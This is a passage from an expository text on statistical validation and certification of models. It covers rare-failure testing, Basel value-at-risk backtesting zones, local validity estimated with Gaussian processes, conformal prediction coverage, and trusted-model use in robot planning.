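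The rule also rejects many valid models. A model that fails 0.5% of the time, half the limit, completes 300 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Allowing one failure in about 475 trials gives the same protection against invalid models and passes this one about 31% of the time. A model passes reliably only if it fails much less often than the limit or the checker runs many more trials.

The trials also have to resemble real use, and someone has to notice every failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021) points out that the trials must all use the same version of the software. Under this rule, a developer who fixes a fault after trial 299 has a new model that has not yet completed any trials.

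### When failures must be very rare

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. At ten minutes per trial, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 50 hours, and showing that it is below one in a million takes 57 years.

Aircraft software has to be more reliable still. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take about ten billion hours on average, which is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. By the rule of three, a clean record would have to last three times as long to show that the system is this reliable.

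Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could save time by fixing faults as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment in which each repair made a program fail less often. For one program, they estimated from the trend that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last of these would alone take about 340,000 years. They quote the reliability researcher Littlewood, who said that even if a system did reach such a level, nobody could confirm it in an acceptable time.

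Some systems avoid the problem because they receive few inputs and engineers can test each one quickly. If a system acts once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes only 16 days. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs per second, so testing it faster than real time is much harder.

For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues give one death per ten billion miles as an example of a very demanding target. To show that a car meets it, the rule of three requires 30 billion miles without a death. By 2020, Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated total is much closer to the requirement, but simulated miles are evidence only to the extent that the simulator is valid, which needs its own check.

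### Adding what is already known

The rule of three does not use what engineers knew before the trials began, which usually includes something about the model's design, the results of earlier checks and the performance of similar models. Bayesian methods can use this knowledge, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that few people have such detailed beliefs, and that the invented details can dominate the result when there are few or no failures.

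Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for less. The assessor states a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal *ε*, and the method then uses the worst prior distribution that fits this statement. For a clean record of *n* trials and a required limit *p*, the worst case is that a good model fails at exactly the rate *ε*, while a bad one fails just more often than *p* and is therefore as hard as possible to detect. The odds that the model meets the limit are then at least

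*θ* / (1 − *θ*) × ((1 − *ε*) / (1 − *p*))<sup>*n*</sup>

This has the same form as the odds formula for precision, with *θ* as the base rate. For a limit of 1% and a goal of 0.01%, it gives the following numbers.

| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 517 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 90% | 76 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three gives about the same answer as starting from even odds. A checker who starts with 90% confidence needs a quarter as many trials, while one who starts with 10% needs far more than 300. In the last row the tests contribute nothing, so the certificate is only as strong as the argument for the 95%. Zhao and colleagues would base such a figure on how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, later proved sound, with some caution about the quality of those records. Without such records, a developer's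 stated confidence is a poor reason to test less.

Prior evidence doesn't make the most extreme targets practical to test either. With 90% confidence in Butler and Finelli's system before testing, one copy would still need about 850,000 years of testing. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. When people certify such systems, their confidence has to come almost entirely from the design and other checks.

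Past operation can supply part of the prior evidence, but its relevance is uncertain when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that moves to a different area. The method gives the car's earlier safe miles partial weight and again takes the worst case. Operators can also claim less at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which operators deploy vehicles in stages and predict safe operation only over a limited future period. Each safe stage supports a stronger prediction for the next, though the people on the road during the early stages bear the risk of collecting that evidence.

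## When the evidence cannot separate valid from invalid

Bank supervisors often have to judge a model on too little evidence, and they publish how often they expect to be wrong. A large bank may use its own model to calculate how much capital (owners' money that can absorb losses) it must hold against trading losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, allows this only if the model's predictions agree well enough with the bank's actual results.

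The comparison, called backtesting, uses value-at-risk, the model's daily estimate of a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is an exception. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year. An accurate model produces 2.5 on average. A day also counts as an exception if the bank can't calculate its loss or its value-at-risk.

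### No cutoff keeps both errors low

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the chance of each error at every cutoff, assuming that exceptions on different days are independent. The table shows five of the cutoffs, and the last column adds their precision for a batch in which half the models are accurate and the rest cover only 98% of outcomes.

| Reject at this many exceptions | Accurate models wrongly rejected | Models with 98% coverage wrongly certified | Models with 97% coverage wrongly certified | Precision |
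|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 93% |
| 3 | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 82% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 67% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 51% |

Rejecting models with five or more exceptions gives a recall of about 89%, but if half of all models are accurate, a third of the certified ones are inaccurate. Rejecting only those with ten or more excludes almost no accurate models, but precision is then barely above the 50% that supervisors would get by certifying everything. If 90% of models are accurate, the base-rate formula gives a precision of about 95% for the five-exception rule and just over 90% for the ten-exception rule.

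The risk figure, an amount of money, is considerably lower at 97% or 98% coverage than at 99%. In its original rules, *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the Committee calculated that if daily results follow a normal distribution, raising coverage from 97% to 99% requires increasing the risk figure by nearly 25%.

Valid and invalid models are hard to tell apart because exceptions are rare. A model with 98% coverage produces five exceptions a year on average, only 2.5 more than an accurate one, and chance can easily hide that difference. *Testing the test* (2016), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, reports that for a related test, wrong acceptance becomes more likely as the sample shrinks and as the model's confidence level rises.

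The Committee rejected the idea of a single cutoff because it concluded that none would give both a low chance of rejecting an accurate model and a low chance of accepting each relevant inaccurate one.

### Charging for doubt

Supervisors instead sort the results into a green zone (up to four exceptions), an amber zone (five to nine) and a red zone (ten or more). The capital requirement is the model's risk figure multiplied by a factor that rises with the number of exceptions. The factor is 1.50 in the green zone, then 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 and 1.92 for five to nine exceptions, and 2.00 in the red zone. In the red zone, supervisors may also forbid the bank to use the model.

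The Committee chose the increases to bring an inaccurate model back to roughly the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage. If results are normally distributed, such a model's risk figure has to rise by about 13% to reach 99% coverage, which matches the increase from 1.50 to 1.70. Ten exceptions imply 96% coverage, which requires a rise of 33% and matches the increase from 1.50 to 2.00. Because the increases are almost exactly what the normal distribution requires, they leave little room for "fat tails", meaning that extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution predicts, although the Committee says it also considered these.

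The next table combines the Committee's probabilities with its multipliers. It assumes normal results and that every bank pays the standard increase.

| True coverage | Green | Amber | Red | Average extra capital charged | Extra capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 11% | 0.03% | 2% | 0% |
| 98% | 44% | 53% | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| 97% | 13% | 65% | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19% | 80% | 32% | 41% |

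Supervisors often can't tell which models are inaccurate, but on average the charge still makes up most of the shortfall for models with 97% or 98% coverage and costs the owners of accurate models very little. A yes-or-no verdict on the same evidence would either leave many inaccurate models unpenalized or ban many accurate ones. The charge varies a lot around its average, though, and a bank whose model has 98% coverage pays nothing extra in 44% of years.

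The Committee is too reassuring about the green zone. It says that accepting these results carries only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate model, which is true at 95% coverage but not at 98%. A model with 98% coverage produces exactly four exceptions, still a green result, in 17.7% of years, compared with 13.4% for an accurate model. If the two models are equally common, a bank with four exceptions is more likely to have the inaccurate one.

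Banks can also avoid the test by using the regulator's standard formula instead of their own models. US regulators proposed new market risk rules in March 2026, according to *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that a US-inspired reform is expected to increase the use of banks' own models only slightly. Backtesting is just one of many requirements that affect this choice, but if a middle verdict costs a bank too much, the bank may give up its model, as it would after a rejection.

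### Which error the rules control

The best-known criticism of the Basel test is that it controls wrong rejections but leaves wrong certifications largely uncontrolled. In *Quality control of risk measures*, de la Peña, Rivera and Ruiz-Mata call the test's limited power a drawback. In slides on the same work, de la Peña and colleagues count only a red result as a rejection. By that definition, supervisors who review ten accurate models a year would wrongly reject one about every 333 years. According to the slides, this almost guarantees that regulators never reject a correct model, but it means they sometimes accept an incorrect one.

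They propose starting the red zone at eight exceptions, which would mean one wrong rejection every 25 years. By the Committee's figures, this would raise the share of 98% models in the red zone from 3% to 13%, and the share of 97% models from 22% to 48%. The change would catch many more invalid models for a small loss of recall, although most 98% models would still fall outside the red zone.

However, their proposal also extends the green zone to five exceptions, which would let 62% of models with 98% coverage through without a charge, up from 44%. The green zone still consists of results that an accurate model could plausibly produce, even though they say they have reversed the null hypothesis to presume the model incorrect. By the rule of three, proving 99% coverage at the usual 5% level takes about 300 days without an exception, so a test that did reverse the burden of proof could not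 certify any model after 250 days.

The criticism is also weaker if an amber result counts as a partial rejection. Under the 1996 rules, a bank in the amber zone had to "prove that their model is fundamentally sound" or accept a higher multiplier. Under the current rules, supervisors will now impose a higher capital requirement. About 56% of models with 98% coverage therefore incur some penalty each year, even though few are banned.

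Another way to draw the zones is to compare the bank's model with the standard method it would otherwise use. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, score both methods on the same days and run the test in both directions. The model is green if the data show that it is better than the standard method, and red if they show that it is worse. Otherwise it is yellow, and the verdict depends entirely on which side has the burden of proof. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, point out that requiring the bank to prove that its model is better limits the chance of replacing an established method with a worse one.

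Fissler and colleagues tried this on 10,000 simulated samples of 250 days. In one scenario, the bank's model used daily market information that the standard method ignored. The comparison put the bank's better model in the green zone about 88% of the time, about as often as the ordinary Basel test did. When they swapped the two methods, the ordinary test tended to accept the bank's cruder model because it didn't include a comparison with the better alternative. Since rejecting a model means going back to existing practice, rejecting the bank's model makes things worse if the standard method would fail the test by a wider margin.

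### More testing, restricted use and monitoring

Outside banking, a certifier who can't decide can usually ask for more tests, allow the model for only some uses, or allow it while monitoring the results. Each option has drawbacks and can become a wrong certification without anyone deciding that the model is valid.

If supervisors tested models over 1,000 trading days, or four years, and rejected those with 15 or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject about 8% of accurate models and wrongly certify about 10% of those with 98% coverage. These error rates are much lower than one year of testing allows, but the model and the markets may both have changed by the end, and users of a good model would have waited four years for it.

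More testing is dangerous if it means trying again until the model passes. A model with 98% coverage has a 44% chance of a green result in any one year. If the bank can use the model after its first green year, the model has a 90% chance of qualifying within four years, assuming the years are independent. Pooling the same four years of data into one test would lead to a wrong certification only about 10% of the time. A certifier who asks for more tests should therefore add the new results to the old ones instead of starting again, unless the developer has really changed the model.

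Restricted use gives up some of the model's benefits to limit the damage if it is bad. Basel supervisors do this for individual trading desks, the teams that trade particular kinds of assets. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, has to use the standard formula while other desks keep their own models. The limit of 12 is lenient, since a desk model with only 95% coverage would meet it about half the time.

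A restriction works only as long as people observe it. If colleagues use the model for something the restriction excludes, as with the braking simulator discussed earlier, they are treating the restricted certificate as a general one. Someone therefore has to check how people use the model, an expense that a plain rejection avoids.

Basel supervisors also compare the daily profits and losses implied by each desk's risk model with those from the bank's main pricing systems. This test has an amber zone too. A desk that already uses its own model may keep it after an amber result, but a desk that has lost permission to use its model must reach green to regain it. This stops desks from switching back and forth, but it also keeps a doubtful model in use if it was approved earlier. For a safety-critical model, the certifier should decide in advance what happens if the doubt is never resolved, and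 a provisional approval that expires is safer than one that continues until someone objects.

Monitoring lets people benefit from the model straight away, but they bear the risk while evidence accumulates. Newer methods at least make it possible to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) describes a way to monitor expected shortfall, the average loss on a bank's worst days. The method accumulates evidence that a bank is understating its risk, and supervisors can stop at any time without raising the chance of a wrong rejection above a set limit. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) examines how the chance of rejection depends on the threshold and sample size.

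The guarantee in these methods again covers wrong rejections. If the monitor has raised no alarm, the model may be valid, or it may be invalid and the monitor needs more data to detect that. People who have used a model for a year without an alarm can easily treat that as proof that the model is valid, even when an invalid model would probably not have triggered an alarm either.

People can explain away even clear warnings. The 1996 rules list causes of exceptions that may not reflect a flaw in the model, including bad luck and a sudden change in the markets. They allow leniency in the red zone for a major market change, but only in extraordinary circumstances. During the market turmoil of the third quarter of 2007, banks' models produced an unusual number of exceptions. De la Peña and Rivera, in *Dynamic backtesting of value-at-risk models under regime change*, observe that risk managers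 tend to regard such a run as temporary. They may sometimes be right, but the bank still loses the money, and a model that fails whenever conditions change is not valid for a use that includes such changes.

### Capital can absorb a loss but not an injury

The Basel multiplier works because the model's error and the remedy are both measured in money. If a model understates possible losses by a known fraction, the bank can hold proportionally more capital, so a loss the model failed to predict reduces that capital instead of bankrupting the bank. A bank that doubts its own model can also protect itself by deliberately reporting a higher risk. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that this lets a firm pass some tests and obliges it to hold more capital.

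The closest equivalent in engineering is a safety margin. If real stopping distances may be up to 13% longer than a simulator predicts, engineers can require 13% more room than the prediction, and the car will still stop in time. Where a margin works, it is better than capital because it prevents the injury instead of paying for it afterward. But it works only for errors in a quantity that engineers can increase, and only up to the size they allowed for. Extra stopping distance won't help if the car's software fails to recognize a pedestrian.

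Charging a developer when the evidence is inconclusive is therefore not enough if the model's errors could hurt people. A fee or an insurance fund gives the developer a reason to improve the model and can compensate victims, but it doesn't make the model safer in the meantime. A middle verdict needs to reduce the danger directly, for example by keeping a human inspector in place or limiting the car's speed.

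Banks can also learn by waiting for exceptions, which hospitals and carmakers can't safely do. Even an accurate model should have two or three exceptions a year, and supervisors wait for five before they raise the charge. If each exception were a serious injury, five would be far too many to wait for. Safety checkers have to count something less harmful, such as near misses or failures on a test track, and they need evidence that those events predict injuries.

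## Valid on average or valid here

Most of the checks so far give one verdict on a whole model, based on its errors over many runs or trading days. That verdict can be right on average and wrong for the case at hand. Suppose a simulator's braking distances are off by 0.5 m on dry roads and by 8 m on ice, and 5% of the test runs are on ice. Its average error is just under 0.9 m, so it meets a tolerance of 1 m, even though its predictions for icy roads are all far outside that tolerance.

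A certifier can avoid this by giving a separate verdict for each region of use. *Quantifying Local Model Validity using Active Learning* (Lämmle, Bogoclu et al., 2024) defines a model as locally valid at an input if its error there is within the tolerance. An input is a full description of a case, such as a speed, a load and a road surface. A model is globally valid only if it is locally valid at every input, which is much harder to achieve than a small average error.

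Separate verdicts also allow a model that would fail as a whole to be used where it is valid. In one of the study's benchmarks, two of the four models had an R² of about 0.1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Yet both were within tolerance at three-quarters or more of all inputs. This shows that an overall score can be a poor guide to validity in a particular region. It doesn't show how often real models are valid, because Lämmle and colleagues chose the tolerances to produce partly valid models.

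Makers of environmental maps face the same problem when they measure a model's accuracy in some places and then apply it to a whole continent. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) describes a partial remedy, the "area of applicability", which is the part of the map where conditions are similar enough to the training data that the measured accuracy can serve as an estimate. Drawing it requires no new measurements, but similarity is only a proxy for accuracy. LaGrassa and Kroemer (2022) note in *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models* that closeness to the training data doesn't always indicate how accurate a model will be on a real robot.

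A local verdict also needs an error tolerance set by the model's intended use. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) trains a classifier to flag unreliable predictions of molecular energies, and defines "unreliable" as an error above a chosen percentile of all the errors. At the 90th percentile, one prediction in ten would be unreliable however good the model was. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) draws the boundary of its trusted region where the F1 score is highest. That may be fine when a mistake mainly misdirects computing time, but someone who used the same method for a braking simulator would be treating wrong certifications and wrong rejections as equally bad.

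### Learning where a model fails

Nobody can test a model at every input, so Lämmle and colleagues build a second model that predicts the first one's error. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that starts from errors measured at some inputs and gives a best guess and a standard deviation for the error at any other input. The standard deviation is small near the measured inputs and grows with distance from them. The procedure has four steps:

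1. Measure the model's error at a few well-spread inputs, ten for each dimension of the input.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to these errors.
3. For thousands of candidate inputs, calculate the probability that the current verdict is wrong.
4. Test the candidate with the highest probability, add the result to the data, and return to step 2.

Most of the tests are near the edges of the valid region, where the model's error is close to the tolerance. Where the error is clearly much smaller or larger than the tolerance, another measurement wouldn't change the verdict. Testing stops when the average probability of a wrong verdict is low enough or the budget runs out.

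The standard verdict certifies every input where the best guess of the error is within the tolerance, regardless of the standard deviation. If the best guess is zero but the standard deviation is twice the tolerance, it certifies the input even though the error has only a 38% chance of being within the tolerance. The cautious verdict certifies an input only if that chance is at least 90%. By the threshold derived earlier, this cutoff suits someone who thinks a wrong certification is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, provided that the probabilities are calibrated.

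The method works best when the error changes smoothly and the measurements are precise. Predictions from models built from decision trees jump from one value to another, and the Gaussian process can only approximate the jumps. In a test with two inputs, the F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.58 when the measurement noise grew to about twice the tolerance. On a real data set with nine inputs, though, about 540 well-chosen points gave nearly the same F1 score as the entire validation set.

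Lämmle and colleagues left open how to handle many more inputs. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (2026) addresses the closely related problem of finding where an unknown function exceeds a threshold. It tolerates misclassified points where the function is within a small margin of the threshold, and suggests making that margin very small for safety-critical uses. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) addresses when to stop testing. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) seeks a guaranteed limit on a model's largest error, but the guarantee depends on a search finding the true maximum, which gets much harder as the number of inputs grows.

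*Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) divides the input space into fixed regions and tests each one separately. Its null hypothesis is that the model matches reality exactly across the region, so a region with few measurements tends to pass. The cautious Gaussian process rejects the model when the standard deviation is large, so the model needs evidence of its validity to pass.

### What the cautious verdict buys

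In the largest benchmarks, Lämmle and colleagues trained four kinds of machine-learning model to imitate two mathematical functions, Michalewicz and Rosenbrock, each with eight inputs. They used 480 measurements to learn each model's errors, then compared the verdicts with the truth at 200,000 other inputs. The table gives their final results, averaged over the four models and 30 repetitions. The last two columns convert these averages into counts per 1,000 valid inputs.

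| Benchmark and verdict | Precision | Recall | Valid inputs certified | Invalid inputs certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michalewicz, standard | 89.7% | 97.1% | 971 | 111 |
| Michalewicz, cautious | 94.0% | 64.8% | 648 | 41 |
| Rosenbrock, standard | 94.5% | 92.1% | 921 | 54 |
| Rosenbrock, cautious | 98.0% | 53.3% | 533 | 11 |

On Michalewicz, the cautious verdict avoids 70 wrong certifications but adds 323 wrong rejections, so it is worth using only if a wrong certification is at least 323/70, or roughly 5, times as bad as a wrong rejection. On Rosenbrock, it avoids 43 and adds 388, so the threshold is roughly 9. The base rate doesn't affect these thresholds, because changing it multiplies both counts by the same factor. They are approximate because precision and recall averaged over four models don't exactly describe any one of them.

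Even the cautious verdict does more harm than certifying nothing if a wrong certification is much worse than a wrong rejection. This happens when it is more than about 16 times as bad on Michalewicz (648/41) and about 49 times as bad on Rosenbrock. Someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad would do better to use neither verdict and to require about 99% confidence instead of 90%.

On Michalewicz, the F1 and F0.5 scores calculated from these averages are higher for the standard verdict (0.91 to 0.86 for F0.5), while F0.1 is higher for the cautious one (0.94 to 0.90). F0.5 ranks the two correctly, because it matches a cost ratio of 4, just below the break-even point. But as explained earlier, an F-score is too lenient even when β matches the cost ratio. Here it still ranks the standard verdict higher up to a ratio of about 10 on Michalewicz and 21 on Rosenbrock, roughly twice the true break-even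 points.

The cautious verdict also changes which tests are worth running. With the standard verdict, targeted testing had higher precision than random testing in all six benchmark settings (both functions, each with two, four and eight inputs). With the cautious verdict, random testing had higher recall in five of the six settings, and its precision was within one percentage point of targeted testing's in all six. On Rosenbrock with eight inputs, random testing had a precision of 97.2% and a recall of 73.7%, compared with 98.0% and 53.3% for targeted testing. Targeted testing is better there only if a wrong certification is at least about 20 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

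Lämmle and colleagues attribute this to limited exploration. Targeted tests cluster near the edges of the valid region, so the Gaussian process's predictions elsewhere remain uncertain, and the cautious verdict rejects large areas where the model is valid. A certifier who plans to use the cautious verdict should therefore spread out more of the tests.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee without assuming that errors change smoothly. In its simplest form, split conformal prediction, the checker measures a model's errors on a fresh set of calibration cases and finds the size that about 90% of them don't exceed. The checker then adds a band extending that far on either side of each new prediction. If the new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, at least 90% of the bands will contain the true value.

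That guarantee is called marginal coverage because it applies to all cases taken together. Conditional coverage is stricter and requires 90% coverage at each input. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, explain that exact conditional coverage is generally impossible without strong assumptions about the data, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives a new version of this result. When inputs vary continuously, a checker almost never sees the same input twice. Without an assumption such as smoothness, the data can't rule out that one exact input behaves differently from its neighbors. The Gaussian process makes this kind of assumption, so its local verdicts are reliable only to the extent that the assumption holds.

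Braun and colleagues show that a band can reach its target coverage on average but fall well short of it for some inputs. They simulated cases with eight features, only one of which affects how widely the outcomes vary, and used a band of constant width with 90% marginal coverage. By their formula, coverage is almost 100% in the middle of that feature's range but only about 66% at either end. Coverage at a given input differs from 90% by an average of 9.8 percentage points.

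A common diagnostic, which sorts cases into groups and compares each group's coverage with the target, missed the problem with 1,500 test cases. The average gap was 1.6 points for the faulty bands, barely more than the 1.4 points for bands with the right coverage everywhere. Another diagnostic, based on the slice of the data with the worst coverage, indicated a problem even when there was none. Braun and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict which bands would contain the outcome. This gave an estimate of 9.1 points for the faulty bands and about zero for the correct ones.

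*The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that coverage can be especially poor for outlying groups, which are often those of greatest concern.

Lämmle and colleagues compared their cautious verdict with three conformal methods on the eight-input benchmarks. The conformal methods certified a model at an input if the whole 90% band around its prediction was within the tolerance. Split conformal bands all have the same width, so the split conformal method certifies a model either at every input or at none. A model that is invalid at 5% of inputs would probably be certified at every input.

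| Method | Michalewicz: precision / recall | Rosenbrock: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 24.9% / 25.0% | 24.6% / 25.0% |
| Conformal, width scaled to predicted error | 90.2% / 33.4% | 93.0% / 43.2% |
| Conformal, approximately conditional | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gaussian process, cautious | 94.0% / 64.8% | 98.0% / 53.3% |

Two of these rows are misleading. With so few data, the approximately conditional method usually produced infinitely wide bands, so it appears to have certified nothing, which made it useless here but not dangerous. If so, its precision is undefined, but the table gives it 0%, the score of a method whose certificates were all wrong.

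The split conformal figures for Michalewicz could arise if the method certified one of the four models everywhere and the other three nowhere. Recall would then be 100% for one model and 0% for three, an average of 25%. If the three models without certificates count as 0% precision, an average precision of 24.9% means that the certified model was valid at more than 99% of inputs. Almost none of the certificates would then be wrong, although the average could be misread as meaning that three-quarters were. It would be fairer to leave precision blank where a method issued no certificates and to report how often this happened.

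This explanation also helps show how much the Gaussian process adds. Across all the benchmark models, 75% to 99% of inputs were valid, so certifying everything would already have a precision in that range. Split conformal prediction rejects a model only if fewer than about 90% of its inputs are valid. With one model at about 99% and three between 75% and 90%, the average share of valid inputs is between about 81% and 92%. The standard verdict's precision of 89.7% on Michalewicz is therefore at most about nine points better than certifying everything, and possibly much less.

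The wrong-certification rate is more alarming. If 81% of the inputs are valid, the standard verdict certifies nearly half of the invalid ones on Michalewicz, and the cautious verdict certifies about 18%. On Rosenbrock, the rates are about 23% and 5%. All four rates are higher if more of the inputs are valid.

### Planning only with trusted models

Some robot planners check, for each move, whether their model can be trusted. They use the model only within its "model precondition", the set of situations and actions where its predictions are accurate enough. In *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models* (LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer, 2024), a robot waters a plant using a model that doesn't include the leaves. A Gaussian process predicts the model's error, and the planner accepts a move only if the predicted error plus two standard deviations is within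 the tolerance. The paper describes this as 98% confidence, which corresponds to treating a wrong acceptance as 49 times as bad as a wrong rejection. The rule starts out more permissive and tightens as the robot learns, because a robot that avoids every doubtful move learns little about where the model fails.

LaGrassa and colleagues consider it more important to exclude bad moves than to keep good ones, because the robot needs only enough good moves to reach its goal. Ordinary recall is a poor measure of whether it has enough, because a planner might succeed with a tenth of the good moves if they form a route to the goal, and fail with 95% of them if every route requires a missing move. In one comparison, a precondition learned from random actions correctly classified most good and bad moves, but the planner never found a route to the goal because the training data included too few moves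 relevant to the task.

A planner can also run out of moves. *Learning When to Trust a Dynamics Model for Planning* (McConachie, Power and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot pulling a rope past hooks. The planner's fast model treats the rope as an elastic band that can shrink to any length, so it can't predict when slack rope will catch. The researchers trained a classifier on about 560,000 moves to identify when the model was unreliable, and it classified 91% of the held-out test moves correctly. When they barred the planner from using any move the classifier rejected, it had no moves left from some starting positions and failed.

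The planner therefore accepts a rejected move with a probability of about 1 in 9,000 at the settings used. With this softer rule, the classifier raised the number of successful attempts from 0 to 20 out of 30 in one difficult scene, and from 1 to 10 out of 30 around a model engine. It helped in all seven simulated scenes, although the most accurate classifier wasn't always the best for planning.

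The softer rule is reasonable for this robot because it stops before it hits anything or overstretches the rope, so a wrong certification usually leads to only one failed attempt. If an unreliable move could injure someone, it would be hard to justify occasionally accepting one so the planner can continue.

A planner with a second model can switch to it where the first is unsafe to use. LaGrassa and Kroemer gave a robot two simple models and a slow simulator for placing a metal rod in a drawer. For each move, the planner uses the fastest model whose predicted error is small enough, and drops the move if no model qualifies. Planning took 3.7 seconds on average, versus 103 seconds with the simulator alone. They also trained the error predictor to avoid underestimates more than overestimates, because an underestimate can make a plan fail on the real robot, while an overestimate makes the planner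 too conservative.

With a fallback, wrongly rejecting the fast model wastes little more than computing time, so the rule can be stricter. But the fallback needs its own check. For lifting and dropping the rod, the simulator's average error was 11.0 cm, compared with 8.3 cm for one of the simple models.

### When one model feeds another

Local validity is harder to judge in a system with several components, because each component gets its inputs from the ones before it. A supplier may have validated a steering controller with clean sensor signals, but the sensor in the finished car may produce noisy ones. The controller's certificate is then correct for the supplier's tests but is weak evidence of how the controller will perform in the car.

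In *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2022) calculate an upper limit on how often a system of several components fails, using test data from only the separate components. They consider it much worse to judge an unreliable system reliable than the reverse, so they assume the worst at every step. They start with the largest plausible difference between the simulated inputs and the real ones. From the first component's test data, they work out how far its real outputs could then be from the simulated outputs, and use this difference as the input difference for the next component. At the end, they find the highest failure rate consistent with the total difference.

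They tried the method on eight problems with a true failure rate of 1%, so any upper limit below 1% was wrong. The table compares it with two simpler methods. One counts failures in the simulation and allows only for sampling error, and the other adds a margin based on a second model fitted to the component tests.

| Simulation | Worst-case method: limits too low | Simulation only: limits too low | Second-model margin: limits too low |
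|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect models, correct inputs | 5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Imperfect models, correct inputs | 0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Perfect models, biased inputs | 0% | 67.5% | 70% |
| Imperfect models, biased inputs | 0% | 67.5% | 75% |

Biased inputs were a much bigger problem than imperfect models. Even when every component model was perfect, the simpler methods gave limits that were too low in more than two-thirds of the runs, because the engineers had simulated the wrong mix of cases.

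The worst-case method is so conservative that its recall is very low. Every system in the study would meet a requirement to fail less than 5% of the time, but the method's average limit is below 5% in only 2 of the 32 combinations of problem and simulation, and in a few it is around 90%. The simpler methods' average limits are below 5% in all 32. Since every system had the same true failure rate, the experiment can't show how many unsafe systems each method would certify. Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are higher than safety-critical uses normally allow, and suggest using them to decide whether a system is ready for expensive real-world tests.

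## Averages over a test campaign and the final result

Many validation methods, including the one by Lämmle and colleagues, collect test points in small batches and revise their verdicts after each batch. Scoring the verdicts each time gives a series of scores called a learning curve. Researchers usually compare methods by either the last score on the curve or the mean of all the scores. The last score measures the verdicts that people will rely on, while the mean mostly reflects earlier verdicts that have since been replaced.

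The two summaries can rank methods in opposite orders:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 (final) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Method B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.805 |

If the certifier will run all four batches, B is better, and its poor start is harmless because nobody acts on the early verdicts. If testing may be cut short, A may be the safer choice. The mean is the expected score when testing is equally likely to end after any of the four batches. If an early end is equally likely after each of the first three batches, B has the higher expected score whenever the chance of finishing all four is above 50%.

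The mean also depends on the length of the campaign. If both methods stayed at their final scores for two more batches, their means would be equal, and a third batch would put B ahead. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) therefore sets its budgets by rule before comparing methods. (In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples to label or test next.) Testing ends when some method reaches 99% of the performance possible with all the data, or when the best method has improved by less than 2% over the last fifth of the campaign.

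### What the mean is good for

Averaging scores over a test campaign counts an early lead many times. Evans, Adams and Anagnostopoulos (2014) point out in *When does Active Learning Work?* that each score depends heavily on the one before. If a method gets ahead in the first few batches and then only keeps pace, it will look better throughout, so the area under its learning curve, which is close to a mean, overstates its advantage.

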